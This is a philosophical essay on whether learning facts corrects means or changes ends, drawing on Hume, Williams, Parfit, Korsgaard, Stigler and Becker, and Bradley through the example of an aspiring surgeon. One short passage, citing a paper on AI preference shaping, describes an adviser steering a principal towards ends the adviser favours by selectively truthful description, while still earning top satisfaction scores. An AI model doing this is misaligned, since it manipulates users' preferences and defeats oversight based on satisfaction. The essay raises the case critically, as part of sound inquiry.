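# Facts that correct means and facts that change ends

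## What is the difference between correcting a means and changing an end?

An end is something a person wants for its own sake. A means is something a person wants only because they believe it leads to something else they want. A man who takes a bus to visit his sister probably wants the visit as an end and the bus ride as a means. If the visit is cancelled, he no longer has a reason to take the bus. Philosophers call the desire for an end intrinsic and the desire for a means instrumental.

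Suppose a man plans to take the bus to visit his sister. If he learns that the bus does not run on Sundays, he takes the train and still wants the visit. This is a means-end fact, a fact about whether, or how well, an action brings about an end the person already has. If he learns what his sister has been saying about him, he may no longer want the visit. Her remarks are then an end-changing fact, because once he takes them in he no longer wants for its own sake what he wanted before. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether learning a fact of this second kind can correct a person or only change him. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, held that reason can fault a desire only if it rests on a false belief or settles on a means that will not work. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) opens with Bertrand Russell's blunter claim that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the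 choice of ends", and then argues against it. Russell's view is usually called instrumentalism.

The word "means" covers more than tools and causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives several ways an action can help bring about an end. Flicking a switch causes the light to come on, playing one measure partly constitutes playing the sonata, registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it, and a vaccination prevents an illness that might have spoiled the school year. An action with only some chance of helping still counts as a means.

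A person can also want the same thing both as an end and as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Schmidtz gives the example of a two-mile run. He might want to run as an end, just to be out running, or as a means to health. But he might also want some aerobic exercise, and then the run is not exactly a means, since the running is the exercise. (Schmidtz calls this a constitutive end.) To tell ends from means, one therefore has to ask people both what they want and what they would do if they no longer had the further goal, or could reach it some other way.

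### Ana and the four things she learns

Ana wants to be a surgeon. She has picked a training programme and is about to apply. In the course of a month she learns four things:

- The programme lacks accreditation, and the licensing board takes only graduates of accredited programmes.
- A surgeon's days include a great deal of standing, waiting, paperwork and nights on call, and some patients die whatever the surgeon does.
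- She wants the career because her father used to praise surgeons at the dinner table.
- According to an argument that a friend puts to her, she ought to work where the need is greater.

The news about accreditation changes Ana's plan but not her goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire explains the mechanism. Somebody who wants one thing concludes, often without noticing, that a second thing would make the first more likely, and so comes to want the second as well. In a rational person, the new desire is stronger the more they want the end and the more useful the means appears. Ana wanted a place on this programme because she badly wanted to operate and thought the programme would get her there. When she learns that it won't, she stops wanting the place but still wants to operate, so she applies elsewhere. An adviser could predict this knowing almost nothing about her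 except her stated goal. Ana herself would say that she had been about to make a mistake by the standard she held all along.

If Ana had wanted the programme partly for itself, say to study beside a friend, the news would matter less. It might also lead her to give up on surgery, without wanting it any less, if the nearest accredited programme is abroad and costs more than her family has. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, an essay on what it is for someone to have a reason to act, observes that when people look for the cheapest or most pleasant way of satisfying one motive, their other motives control the search. The adviser can correct Ana's belief about the programme, but whether any accredited one is worth its price depends on what else she wants.

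The account of a surgeon's days is harder to classify. Ana may have no false beliefs about how to become a surgeon and still find, on hearing what the work is like, that she does not want it. Williams says that someone who has not imagined a prospect fully enough may get a "more concrete sense of what would be involved" and lose his desire for it, and that imagination can also create new desires. So Ana might instead want to be a surgeon more, or she might narrow her goal to a branch of surgery with less night work. If she made a mistake, it was about the end and not the means.

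Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a similar case, in which a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so correcting his mistakes about means would not change the desire. Many philosophers respond to such cases with the informed-desire theory, which holds that what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew and vividly appreciated the facts. Heathwood's simpler answer is that eating the pie satisfies one desire but frustrates many others, such as the desire not to feel sick.

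Some of what Ana hears about surgeons works in that simpler way. If she already wants to spend her evenings with her family, the nights on call would interfere with an end she already has, and to that extent they are a means-end fact. But if she watches an operation and feels no interest, no end she had before explains the change. An adviser who sees Ana change her mind often can't tell which of these happened, and Ana may not know either.

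Her father's praise bears only on how Ana came to want to be a surgeon, not on the route or the work, and she could reasonably be unmoved by it. Schmidtz separates people's reasons for taking up an end from their reasons for later pursuing it. In his example, Kate chose medicine as a teenager because she wanted to settle on a career, and afterwards pursued it for its own sake. Ana may likewise have first wanted to be a surgeon because of her father's praise and now want it for its own sake. But she may instead resemble another version of Kate, who wants to be a surgeon only for the prestige and loses her grounds for the career if she stops caring about prestige. If Ana finds that she has been after her father's good opinion, then surgery was a means all along and she had misdescribed her own end. She might also feel that the wish is less her own than she had supposed, and want to be a surgeon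 less for that reason, although nothing she believed about surgery has turned out to be false.

The friend's argument is the only one with a conclusion about what Ana ought to do. Philosophers do defend arguments of this kind. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi (2020) describes what he calls the maximalist view, that people must choose the work that does the most good overall, whether they build wells or earn a banker's salary and give much of it away. He rejects this view. Suppose Stella proposes to Truman, and the marriage would delight Stella, her family and all their friends but devastate Truman. Nobody thinks he must accept. Cholbi holds that choosing a career, like choosing to marry, is a choice about who one is going to become, and that such choices should be largely up to the person making them. He asks somewhat more of people when they pick a particular job within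 a career. There, he thinks they owe the world a fair share of the effort to improve it, though not the most they could do.

Ana could therefore accept her friend's whole argument and leave surgery for public health, accept part of it and become a surgeon in a region that has few, or side with Cholbi and keep the career she had in mind. Choosing among these is unlike correcting a misreading of a list of accredited programmes, and an adviser who tells Ana that the argument has corrected her has taken a side in a dispute among well-informed people. But if Ana already wanted, as an end, to do as much good as she can, figures on where surgeons are scarce would be means-end facts for her.

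At the other extreme, she might have no motive that the argument could appeal to. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams thought it very plausible that all such claims, which are supposed to hold whatever the person's motives, are false.

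### Acting for somebody else

A principal is the person for whom an adviser, agent or assistant acts. Usage varies a little. The AI company Anthropic, in presenting the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, counts itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users all as principals. Suppose Ana, the principal, asks somebody to submit her application.

An adviser who took Ana's request literally would try to get her into the unaccredited programme. Heathwood has an example that shows what is wrong with this. A woman wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. She has to cancel the trip, it snows anyway, and the snow does her no good. A place on the unaccredited programme would likewise give Ana what she asked for without helping her achieve the end behind her request.

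John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought the bystander should only warn him, since only the person crossing can judge whether his motive is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children and for people in no state to reflect.

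A natural view is that an adviser should serve the principal's informed preference, meaning what the principal would prefer if they had the relevant facts. Iason Gabriel reaches this idea in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) after considering whether an AI system should follow a person's instructions, their intentions, or the preferences their behaviour reveals. Following any of these can go wrong when the person is misinformed. Gabriel adds that informed preferences may still need limits, because on Hume's view a fully informed person could still have any end, including a harmful one.

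Ana's case raises a different difficulty. Her informed preference reflects the news about accreditation, but also the account of a surgeon's days and possibly her father's praise and her friend's argument. If she knew all of this, she might want to be a teacher, and an adviser acting on that preference would withdraw her application.

Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, attacked a political version of this step. He granted that it can sometimes be right to coerce people for their own good. But he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses, because whoever does so can then ignore the person's real wishes in the name of his "true" ones. Berlin was writing about states and political theories, which matter far more than one withdrawn application. Still, the adviser has treated a prediction that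 Ana would stop wanting surgery as her decision. The prediction could be wrong. Even if it is right, Ana has not made the change, and she might have liked to make it herself.

One could reply that Mill's bystander also acts on a prediction, namely that the man would turn back if he knew about the bridge. But this prediction seems to rely on an end the man has now, staying out of the river, while the forecast about Ana relies on an end she would have later. That distinction helps, but the bystander can still be wrong about the man's present end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* retells the story with a man who speaks only Japanese and cannot understand a warning. On the view it calls soft paternalism, a bystander may stop him to find out whether he knows about the bridge, but must let him go on if he knows and wants to die.

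An adviser can also cause a change of goal instead of predicting it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems affect their users' preferences, argues that satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins compliance by shaping what they come to want. Suppose Ana's adviser finds places on nursing courses easier to fill and persuades her to choose nursing. She ends up content and would give the adviser full marks in any satisfaction survey. Moving a person towards an end that the adviser favours is steering, and it does not require a false statement. It might be enough to describe a surgeon's worst nights truthfully and leave out the good ones.

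Under the means-only rule, which is one response to both dangers, an adviser corrects mistakes about means and does not try to change ends. The closest position in older debates is what the Stanford entry on paternalism calls weak paternalism. A weak paternalist may restrain someone who jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but not someone who jumps because he believes it is important to be spontaneous. Weak paternalism concerns interfering with people against their will, whereas the means-only rule mostly governs what an adviser tells them, so less is usually at stake. Even so, many people would grab the spontaneous jumper too, and would not think they had wronged him. It is also unclear what the means-only rule requires when Ana asks what surgeons do all day. A truthful answer may end her wish to become one, but an adviser who declines to answer, to avoid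 changing that wish, withholds something she asked to know.

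## Did Hume show that reason can correct only means?

The means-only rule would be easy to defend if Hume had shown that nobody can be mistaken about an end, because an adviser would then miss no mistakes by leaving ends alone. Hume argued for something close to this in a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and much of the argument holds up. But it supports only the narrower claim that reasoning by itself does not give anyone an end. It doesn't follow that facts can correct only means, and in one of Hume's own examples a fact seems to remove an end.

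### The argument in the Treatise

Hume attacked the view, which he found in both philosophy and ordinary talk, that reason and passion conflict over what a person does and that reason ought to win. By "passion" he meant desires and emotions generally. He set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion.

Hume begins by distinguishing between working out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and working out from experience what causes what. He argues that mathematics alone moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to know what sum will settle them, so the arithmetic matters to him only as a way to learn about causes and effects.

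Reasoning about causes moves people only if they already care about something. Someone who expects pleasure or pain from a thing feels drawn to it or averse to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever he thinks would cause or prevent it. If he is indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning that one leads to the other won't move him. The list of accredited programmes changes Ana's plans because she wants to operate, but someone with no interest in surgery could read the same list and do nothing.

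Hume then argues that only an impulse can hold back another impulse. If reasoning produces no impulses, it cannot restrain any. When people think their reason has overcome a desire, he believes that another passion has usually overcome it, one so calm that they mistook it for reason. This is the context of his remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, finds the "ought" puzzling and suggests that Hume may only mean that people ought to think of reason in this way.

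Someone could accept Hume's argument about what gets people to act and still hold that reasoning shows certain desires to be irrational, even if people go on having them. His next argument is meant to rule this out. A belief can be false because it represents something and may represent it wrongly. Hume says that a passion represents nothing. A man's anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. A passion therefore can't be false, and so it can't be contrary to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* calls this the Representation Argument and notes that interpreters disagree about whether it is sound.

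Hume's claim that passions are original and so represent nothing is probably wrong as he states it. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, objects that people are afraid *of* something and hope *for* something. We can't tell grief from fear by a knotted stomach and a racing heart, so we have to mention the dead friend or the threat of violence. Mattey's worry is more technical. In Hume's theory, ideas are copies of impressions, and sense impressions are as original as passions. If nothing original represents anything, it is hard to see how ideas represent objects.

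Still, a desire can be about something without being true or false. Ana's wish to be a surgeon is about surgery, but it is not a claim that she is one or will be. Piper herself draws only a weak conclusion from her objection. It would exclude only self-contradictory ends, such as being fashionably thin while eating Black Forest torte on demand. She thinks even this sets no standard for ends, since an impossible object can't be an end at all. So Hume's conclusion can stand without his premise, at least for anyone who doesn't think that to desire a thing is to believe it good.

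### The fruit and the petrol

Hume allows that people call a passion unreasonable when someone fears or hopes for something that does not exist, or when he chooses means that won't achieve what he wants. Even then, Hume adds, strictly speaking the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion.

Hume gives two brief examples. He may want a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". He may also will certain actions as means to some good, but he becomes indifferent to them when he finds that they won't produce it.

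In the first example, Hume wanted the fruit, learned something about it, and stopped wanting it. Nobody showed him a better way to get it, so only the second example is about choosing means. One could reply that he wanted a pleasant taste all along and the fruit was a way of getting one. This reply has some force, because Hume thinks that desires usually begin with the prospect of pleasure or pain. But he calls only the willing of the actions "secondary". And eating a fruit for its taste is more like Schmidtz's run, which is itself the exercise, than like taking a bus to the orchard.

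The reply also proves too much. If the fruit is only a means to pleasure, then surgery is presumably a means to whatever satisfaction Ana expects from it, and nearly everything she could learn about a surgeon's days becomes a means-end fact. An adviser could then talk her out of surgery while claiming to have left her ends unchanged. Hume himself did not think that all desires work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he counted among the passions some instincts, such as the desire that good should come to people one loves, that produce pleasure and pain rather than arise from them.

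When someone corrects Hume's belief about how the fruit tastes, his desire for it also ends, and that desire was not for a means in any ordinary sense. It makes little difference here that Hume blames the judgment and not the passion.

Bernard Williams allowed for this in *Internal and external reasons*. He starts from a crude theory that people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy some desire of theirs. He calls it sub-Humean to avoid attributing it to Hume. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams says that the man only thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. A desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong in thinking that the action would serve it.

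The petrol example fits either description. If the man's desire is to drink what is in this bottle, it rests on a false belief. If his desire is for gin, he is mistaken only about how to satisfy it. The second description seems better, because he cares about the bottle only as a source of gin. It is harder to choose in the fruit example. So one can't always tell from the fact alone whether it corrects an end or a means.

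Williams also thinks deliberation can do much more than Hume seems to allow. A person starts from a "motivational set", Williams's term for their desires, loyalties, projects and habits of emotional reaction. In his view, finding a cause of something one wants is not yet practical reasoning. People also work out an order in which they can do several things they want, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them, or settle on what would make an evening entertaining. In doing so they can lose desires and acquire new ones, particularly if they imagine a prospect more fully. Williams says explicitly that some notions of rationality are not purely about means and ends.

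Williams keeps Hume's starting point, that a new motive counts as rational only if the person could reach it by deliberating from motives they already have. This is why he doubted that Owen Wingrave had any reason to join the army. The family's rhetoric might move Owen to want a military career, and even to believe that he had a reason to want one. Williams argues that this would not vindicate the family, because they need Owen to reach this view by considering the matter correctly, and he has no motive to begin from.

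But Williams thinks that one often can't tell deliberation from being swept along, because rational thought shades into inspiration and conversion without any definite line between them. This is harmless in a theory of what it means to have a reason, but more troubling for an adviser. Suppose Ana gives up surgery after an hour with an eloquent nurse. On Williams's theory, she could have deliberated her way to a new end or been converted by the nurse, and the theory may not settle which.

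### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thought that Hume went wrong much earlier, by assuming that reasoning is concerned only with beliefs. Parfit argued that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that a desire may be open to criticism because nothing about its object is worth wanting. He was fairly permissive, and didn't think it irrational to love cold showers, to hate the squeak of chalk, or to wish on a whim that there were parsley on the moon. He thought the clear cases of irrationality were preferences that draw an arbitrary line among pains and pleasures.

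Parfit's best-known case is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is merely part of a conventional calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain like anybody else. Parfit says that the agony's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

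Nobody has this preference, but Parfit thought it was a cruder version of preferences people do have. Many people care less about a pain the further in the future it is. Parfit imagines a man whose concern drops all at once, so that he cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. This man would rather have three weeks of pain in thirteen months than two weeks of pain in eleven months.

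Most readers probably agree that something is wrong with both men, but it is less clear that Hume has to. He had said that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater, and the man who doesn't mind Tuesdays does just that. A follower of Hume might try to explain the oddity as a disorder within the man's own preferences, since he treats one day unlike the other six. *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010), a blog post on Parfit's later book *On What Matters*, reports that Parfit rejected this explanation. In his view a preference is arbitrary only when no facts about the two things give a reason to prefer one of them. The charge of irrationality therefore depends on reasons that do not come from what the man cares about. Hume's followers deny that such reasons exist, so the example makes their view look strange but does not refute it.

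Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, and Richard Chappell describes and criticizes her reply in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street distinguishes two versions of the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets having booked the operation. His earlier self plots against his Tuesday self, who tries to undo the plot, almost as if another person took over his body once a week. Any wrong is then partly a moral one, done to somebody who would not have consented. In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, stays indifferent on Tuesdays too. He feels the pain but remains detached from it, somewhat as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. Street argues that Indy no longer seems obviously irrational if one imagines him in detail.

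Chappell answers that Indy has an ordinary preference for having his pains on days when they won't make him suffer. To test this, he imagines Indy choosing between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, which an experience machine would make him feel in full, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday. If Indy picks the Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks the Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man. This is a good objection to using Indy, but it doesn't affect Street's first version, which is closer to what Parfit wrote because Parfit's man minds pain normally once Tuesday arrives.

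Parfit's man has no false beliefs. This matters to an adviser because, if the man's end is irrational, no further fact about calendars or operations would correct it. Whether an end is open to criticism is a separate question from whether information would change it. Ana might lose her wish to be a surgeon after watching an operation, although the wish was reasonable both before and after. Parfit's man might listen to everything an adviser had to tell him and still keep his appointment.

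### Vinegar, heroin and "ought"

Instrumentalists usually assume that reason requires people to take the means to their ends, and argue only over whether it requires anything else. Christine Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, challenges them to explain even that requirement.

Suppose a woman adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka. She is mistaken but not irrational, because the drink makes sense given what she believes. She would be irrational only if she broke a principle of reason given her own beliefs. Many instrumentalists assume that anyone who fails to take the means to an end either didn't really want the end or misjudged the means. If they are right, nobody can break the instrumental principle, and it merely describes how people react when they learn what works. Korsgaard remarks that if people reliably cried and stamped their feet when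 criticised, nobody would conclude that reason required it. On the instrumentalists' assumption, "You ought to see a dentist" would be a prediction that you would go if you understood the facts, like saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now.

Korsgaard's own solution is to separate willing an end from wanting it. To will an end is to set oneself to bring it about, so someone who wills an end and then does nothing has failed by her own standard. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard goes further and argues that there can be no requirement to take the means unless some ends are required as well. The thought may be that a person with no reason to keep her end could escape any demand by dropping it as soon as the means became tiresome. An instrumentalist might answer that this is acceptable, because reason requires only that she take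 the means or give up the end. That seems a possible position, but it gives reason a much smaller role than people usually have in mind when they say that reason governs means.

It is also uncertain whether Hume was an instrumentalist in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute between those who think he was and those who read him as a sceptic, for whom reason imposes no requirements on action. Hume never says whether failing to take a known means is contrary to reason. If the sceptical reading is right, Korsgaard's argument does not apply to him, but his view does not support the means-only rule either. He would have shown only that people who learn that an action won't work tend to stop wanting to do it, just as people who learn that a fruit tastes bad tend to stop wanting the fruit. Both would be effects of facts on desires, and there would be no more reason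 to call one a correction by reason than the other.

Korsgaard (1986) argues in *Skepticism about practical reason* that doubts about whether reason can move people depend on a prior doubt about whether it has any guidance to give. This seems to be true of the Treatise. Hume lists two kinds of reasoning, about ideas and about causes, and finds that neither moves anyone by itself. If there were also reasoning about what to pursue, its conclusions might move a rational person, and Hume's survey of the other two kinds would not show otherwise. He gives no separate argument that his list is complete.

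Korsgaard's lecture also contains a useful warning for advisers. Someone who tells the woman with the vinegar "You do not really want to drink that" is right. But a heroin addict does want the heroin, in a familiar sense, and an adviser who tells him otherwise is relying on an unstated view about what he ought to want. That view may well be correct, but it is about his ends, so the adviser can't present it as a correction about means.

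### Did Hume mean it?

Some ends look irrational however efficiently people pursue them. Piper mentions John Rawls's example of a man who wants only to count blades of grass, and Howard Hughes, who spent his last years drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films and accumulating money. If reason only finds means, we cannot use it to criticize either man's ends. Several commentators have therefore tried to show that Hume allowed for rational ends, and Piper sets out a careful version of their case before rejecting it.

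The case rests on the calm passions, such as kindness to children and a general desire for one's own good. In his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume observes that people form settled preferences among their aims when they consider them from a distance, then abandon those preferences when some small pleasure comes near. In the *Treatise*, he describes a "steady and general" point of view from which people correct for their own position when judging someone's character, much as they allow for distance when judging an object's size. It would be natural to call an end rational if a person would still have it from that point of view.

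Even as a proposal, this has difficulties. Piper notes that a person can be entirely calm and still entirely convinced that her own interests come first. Distance is also ambiguous. A person may stand back from what she wants today to consider her life as a whole, or stand back from herself to consider everybody impartially. Ana might remain set on surgery when she considers her life as a whole, but feel the force of her friend's argument when she considers everybody impartially. Some of Hume's remarks suggest the first kind of distance and some the second.

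Piper concludes that it fails as a reading of Hume, who meant exactly what he said. The texts she quotes support her. In the passage about distant aims, Hume says that calm passions produce people's settled preferences, and that people attribute these preferences to reason only "by a natural abuse of terms". But Piper also thinks Hume's view has unacceptable consequences that his defenders cannot remove.

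### Which facts change an end

Even on Piper's strict reading, Hume expected facts to do more than redirect people towards what they already wanted. In a passage Piper quotes from Book 3 of the *Treatise*, Hume says that reason can influence conduct in two ways. It can discover causes and effects, or it can excite a passion by informing someone that "a proper object" of that passion exists. For example, a woman who has never heard of a certain disease has no desire to see its victims cured. When she reads about them, she may come to want them cured for their own sake, not as a means to anything else.

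Hume would say that the news could move her only because she already had some sympathy, and perhaps she did. But this can be said whenever a fact changes what somebody wants, and it is hard to think of a case that would count against it. The same is true of Williams's motivational set, since it includes dispositions that may never have shown themselves before. The claim that reasoning needs some prior concern is therefore compatible with people's ends changing a great deal, or hardly at all, as they learn more. If the woman's brother reads the same report and believes it but is unmoved, Hume can say that he lacked her sympathy. But Hume could not have told an adviser beforehand which of them would send money.

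## Can every change of preference be split into a change of belief and a change of value?

Decision theorists have a more exact version of Hume's picture. They represent a person's beliefs by probabilities and her values by numbers called utilities, and they assume that she prefers whichever action has the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action and each *o* is an outcome it might have. P(o | a) is the probability she gives to that outcome if she takes the action, and U(o) is how much she wants it. Multiplying the two for each possible outcome and adding the results gives the action's expected utility. The numbers conveniently summarize what people would choose, though few people do this sum in their heads.

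On the standard view, learning something changes a person's probabilities and leaves her utilities alone. This requires describing outcomes so fully that nothing else she could learn would affect how much she wants them. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from*, explain that on this view people never change their fundamental preferences over fully specified outcomes, only the preferences over actions that they derive from those fundamental preferences.

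The news about accreditation fits this view well. Suppose Ana gives a utility of 100 to becoming a surgeon through the programme she has picked, 90 to becoming one through a programme in another city, and 0 to not becoming one. She thinks she has a 0.7 chance of qualifying through the first programme and a 0.6 chance through the other. Their expected utilities are 70 and 54, so she prefers the first. When she learns that the first programme's graduates cannot get a licence, her 0.7 becomes 0, but she wants each outcome as much as before. The first programme's expected utility is now 0 and the other's is still 54, so she applies to the other.

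The formula also covers uncertain news. If Ana has only heard a rumour that the programme lacks accreditation, and gives it probability r, the programme is worth 70 × (1 − r) to her. This falls below 54 when r exceeds about 0.23, so a rumour she thought 10% likely to be true should not change her plans.

### Much patient contact or little

Suppose that Ana's utility for being a surgeon falls from 100 to 40 when she hears what the days are like. This looks like a change of value, since being a surgeon was the outcome and she now wants it less than half as much. But "being a surgeon" is far from a full description. One could divide it into surgery with much patient contact, which Ana values at 120, and surgery with little, which she values at 20. If the account lowers her probability of much contact from 0.8 to 0.2, the sums are:

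Before: 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 20 = 100

After: 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 20 = 40

The fall is the same size, but it now comes entirely from a change of belief. Someone who saw only that Ana had lost interest in surgery could not tell which description was right. This is one reason it is hard to infer people's beliefs and goals from their behaviour.

One can write almost any change of preference as a change of belief. If the two kinds of surgery were worth 200 and 0, a fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.2 would give the same result. A theorist could even invent a feature such as "surgery of a kind I would enjoy", and then every change of taste would count as a discovery about what one enjoys. It is more useful to ask what else must be true of Ana for the belief version to be correct.

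If only Ana's beliefs changed, she must already have preferred surgery with much contact by a wide margin. If a hospital offered her a post that guaranteed it, she should value the post at 120, which is more than surgery was worth to her before she heard anything. What she heard must also have been strong evidence, because her odds on much contact went from 4 to 1 in favour to 4 to 1 against. By Bayes's rule, which determines how far evidence should shift a probability, a shift that large requires evidence sixteen times as likely if surgeons have little contact with patients as if they have much. A good survey of surgeons' working hours might be that strong. A film about one dreadful night probably isn't, so if the film alone lowered the value Ana put on surgery from 100 to 40, it presumably did more than inform her.

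The choice of description also affects what counts as a means. On the coarser description, surgery was Ana's end and the account changed it. On the finer one, her end was surgery with plenty of patient contact, becoming a surgeon was a gamble on getting it, and the account was a means-end fact about the odds of that gamble. An adviser who follows the means-only rule could therefore justify telling her nearly anything by describing her goal finely enough. He would need some evidence that Ana already had the finer preference, beyond the fact that the numbers can be made to fit it.

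### Stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, took a related idea much further and proposed that economists should try to explain behaviour without appealing to changes in tastes or to important differences in taste between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which there is no point in arguing about because they will be the same next year and are the same for everyone.

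Stigler and Becker's method is to treat people as wanting more basic goods, which they call commodities, rather than the things they buy. Households produce these commodities from purchases, time and skill. For example, a man may listen to more music the more of it he hears. Stigler and Becker say that he wanted musical appreciation all along and that practice has made him better at getting it from an hour's listening, whereas most people would say that he has acquired a taste for music. He now needs less listening time to get the same appreciation, so he consumes more of it.

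Stigler and Becker think each dose of heroin makes euphoria harder to produce later, so a user who is unwilling to give up much euphoria will take increasing amounts of heroin and still get less euphoria. They explain fashion by saying that people want social distinction, which last year's coat no longer provides.

The account of fashion is fairly convincing, and it is a useful warning against assuming that somebody's ends have changed when only the means have. The account of heroin is less convincing, because heroin acts directly on the brain, and it would be surprising if it changed how hard euphoria is to obtain but nothing about what the user wants. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof". They defend it as a research policy because an economist who attributes a puzzle to changing tastes stops looking for an explanation. That may be a good reason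 for economists to adopt it, but it isn't evidence about what happened to Ana.

Stigler and Becker's claim that people's tastes are alike seems weaker still. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2014) reports a field experiment, based on their framework, in which a randomised intervention changed people's opportunities. It found considerable differences between individuals in indicators of risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence. Stigler and Becker could reply that such indicators don't measure tastes for basic commodities, but that reply would make their claim very hard to test.

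The music example also suggests that preferences can change because a person gains a skill, not only because their beliefs or values change. On Stigler and Becker's account, the listener has acquired a skill while his tastes stayed constant, and he need not have learned any fact about music. If Ana spent a month assisting in a hospital and became keener on surgery, part of the reason might be that she had become good at it.

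### When learning does more than inform

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, allows that preferences can change because of beliefs or because of tastes, and works out what a change of belief should do to the rest of a person's preferences. He uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which people assign a desirability to any proposition, roughly how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. If X and Y cannot both be true, then:

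v(X or Y) = [v(X) × p(X) + v(Y) × p(Y)] / p(X or Y)

Let X be surgery with much patient contact and Y surgery with little. If Ana thinks X is four times as likely as Y, the formula gives 100 for being a surgeon, as before. An advantage of this version is that "being a surgeon" and "being a surgeon with much patient contact" both have desirabilities, so nobody has to decide which is the real outcome.

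Bradley gives a good example of learning that doesn't change values. He is choosing a wine to take to a dinner party, and he prefers white if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. When he phones them and finds out which it is, he adopts the preference he already had for that case. Ana does the same if she has always given surgery with little contact a value of 20 and still does after learning that this is the kind she would get.

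But Bradley points out that how a person learns something can affect her attitudes, apart from what she learns. His examples are finding out the consequences of heavy drinking by drinking heavily, and finding out that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. In such cases, her attitudes after learning something may differ from those she had on the supposition that it was true.

Suppose Ana spends a week on the wards. Her probability of much contact falls from 0.8 to 0.2. She also finds patients less rewarding company than she expected, so the value she places on surgery with much contact falls from 120 to 70. Surgery as a whole is now worth 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30 to her, which is 70 points less than before. We can ask how many of those points are due to the change in her beliefs.

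| | Loss from belief | Loss from value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the probabilities first (100 → 40 → 30) | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Change the values first (100 → 60 → 30) | 30 | 40 | 70 |

Both calculations are correct. They differ because the odds of meeting patients matter less to Ana once she cares less about meeting them. One could average the two, but the average would be a convention and not a discovery about her. So even if everybody agrees on how to describe the outcomes, and on every number before and after the week, there may be no fact about how much of the change was belief. (Someone could also say that Ana's fall from 120 to 70 was itself a correction of belief, about how much she would enjoy the patients, and describe the outcomes more finely again.)

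*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares three models that differ in what they hold fixed. In the strictest, new information explains every change of preference. A looser model also lets people's prior beliefs change, and the most general lets their fundamental desires change too. Only the most general model fits Ana's week on the wards as the table describes it.

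None of these models determines whether Ana ought to care less about patients. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2013) describes Bradley's approach as working out how a person's preferences should adjust to stay consistent when some of them have changed. Grüne-Yanoff criticises the approach as unrealistic and as neglecting an important way preferences change. David Lewis produced a well-known formal result against a more ambitious proposal, which treats the desire itself as a belief about what is good.

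### Facts that start to matter

People can also change their preferences by starting to pay attention to something they already knew, without learning anything or coming to value anything differently. Dietrich and List build a model around this, in which people prefer one option to another because of certain properties that motivate them at the time, and these properties can vary with the context.

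Dietrich and List illustrate the model with cakes that vary in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. If only sweetness motivates a woman, she will choose a sweet, unhealthy cake over a plain, healthy one, but if only healthiness motivates her, she will choose the plain one. Her beliefs about the cakes are the same in both cases, and so is her ranking of combinations of properties, which they call her weighing relation. In their example, she ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither, so if both properties motivate her, she chooses the plain cake.

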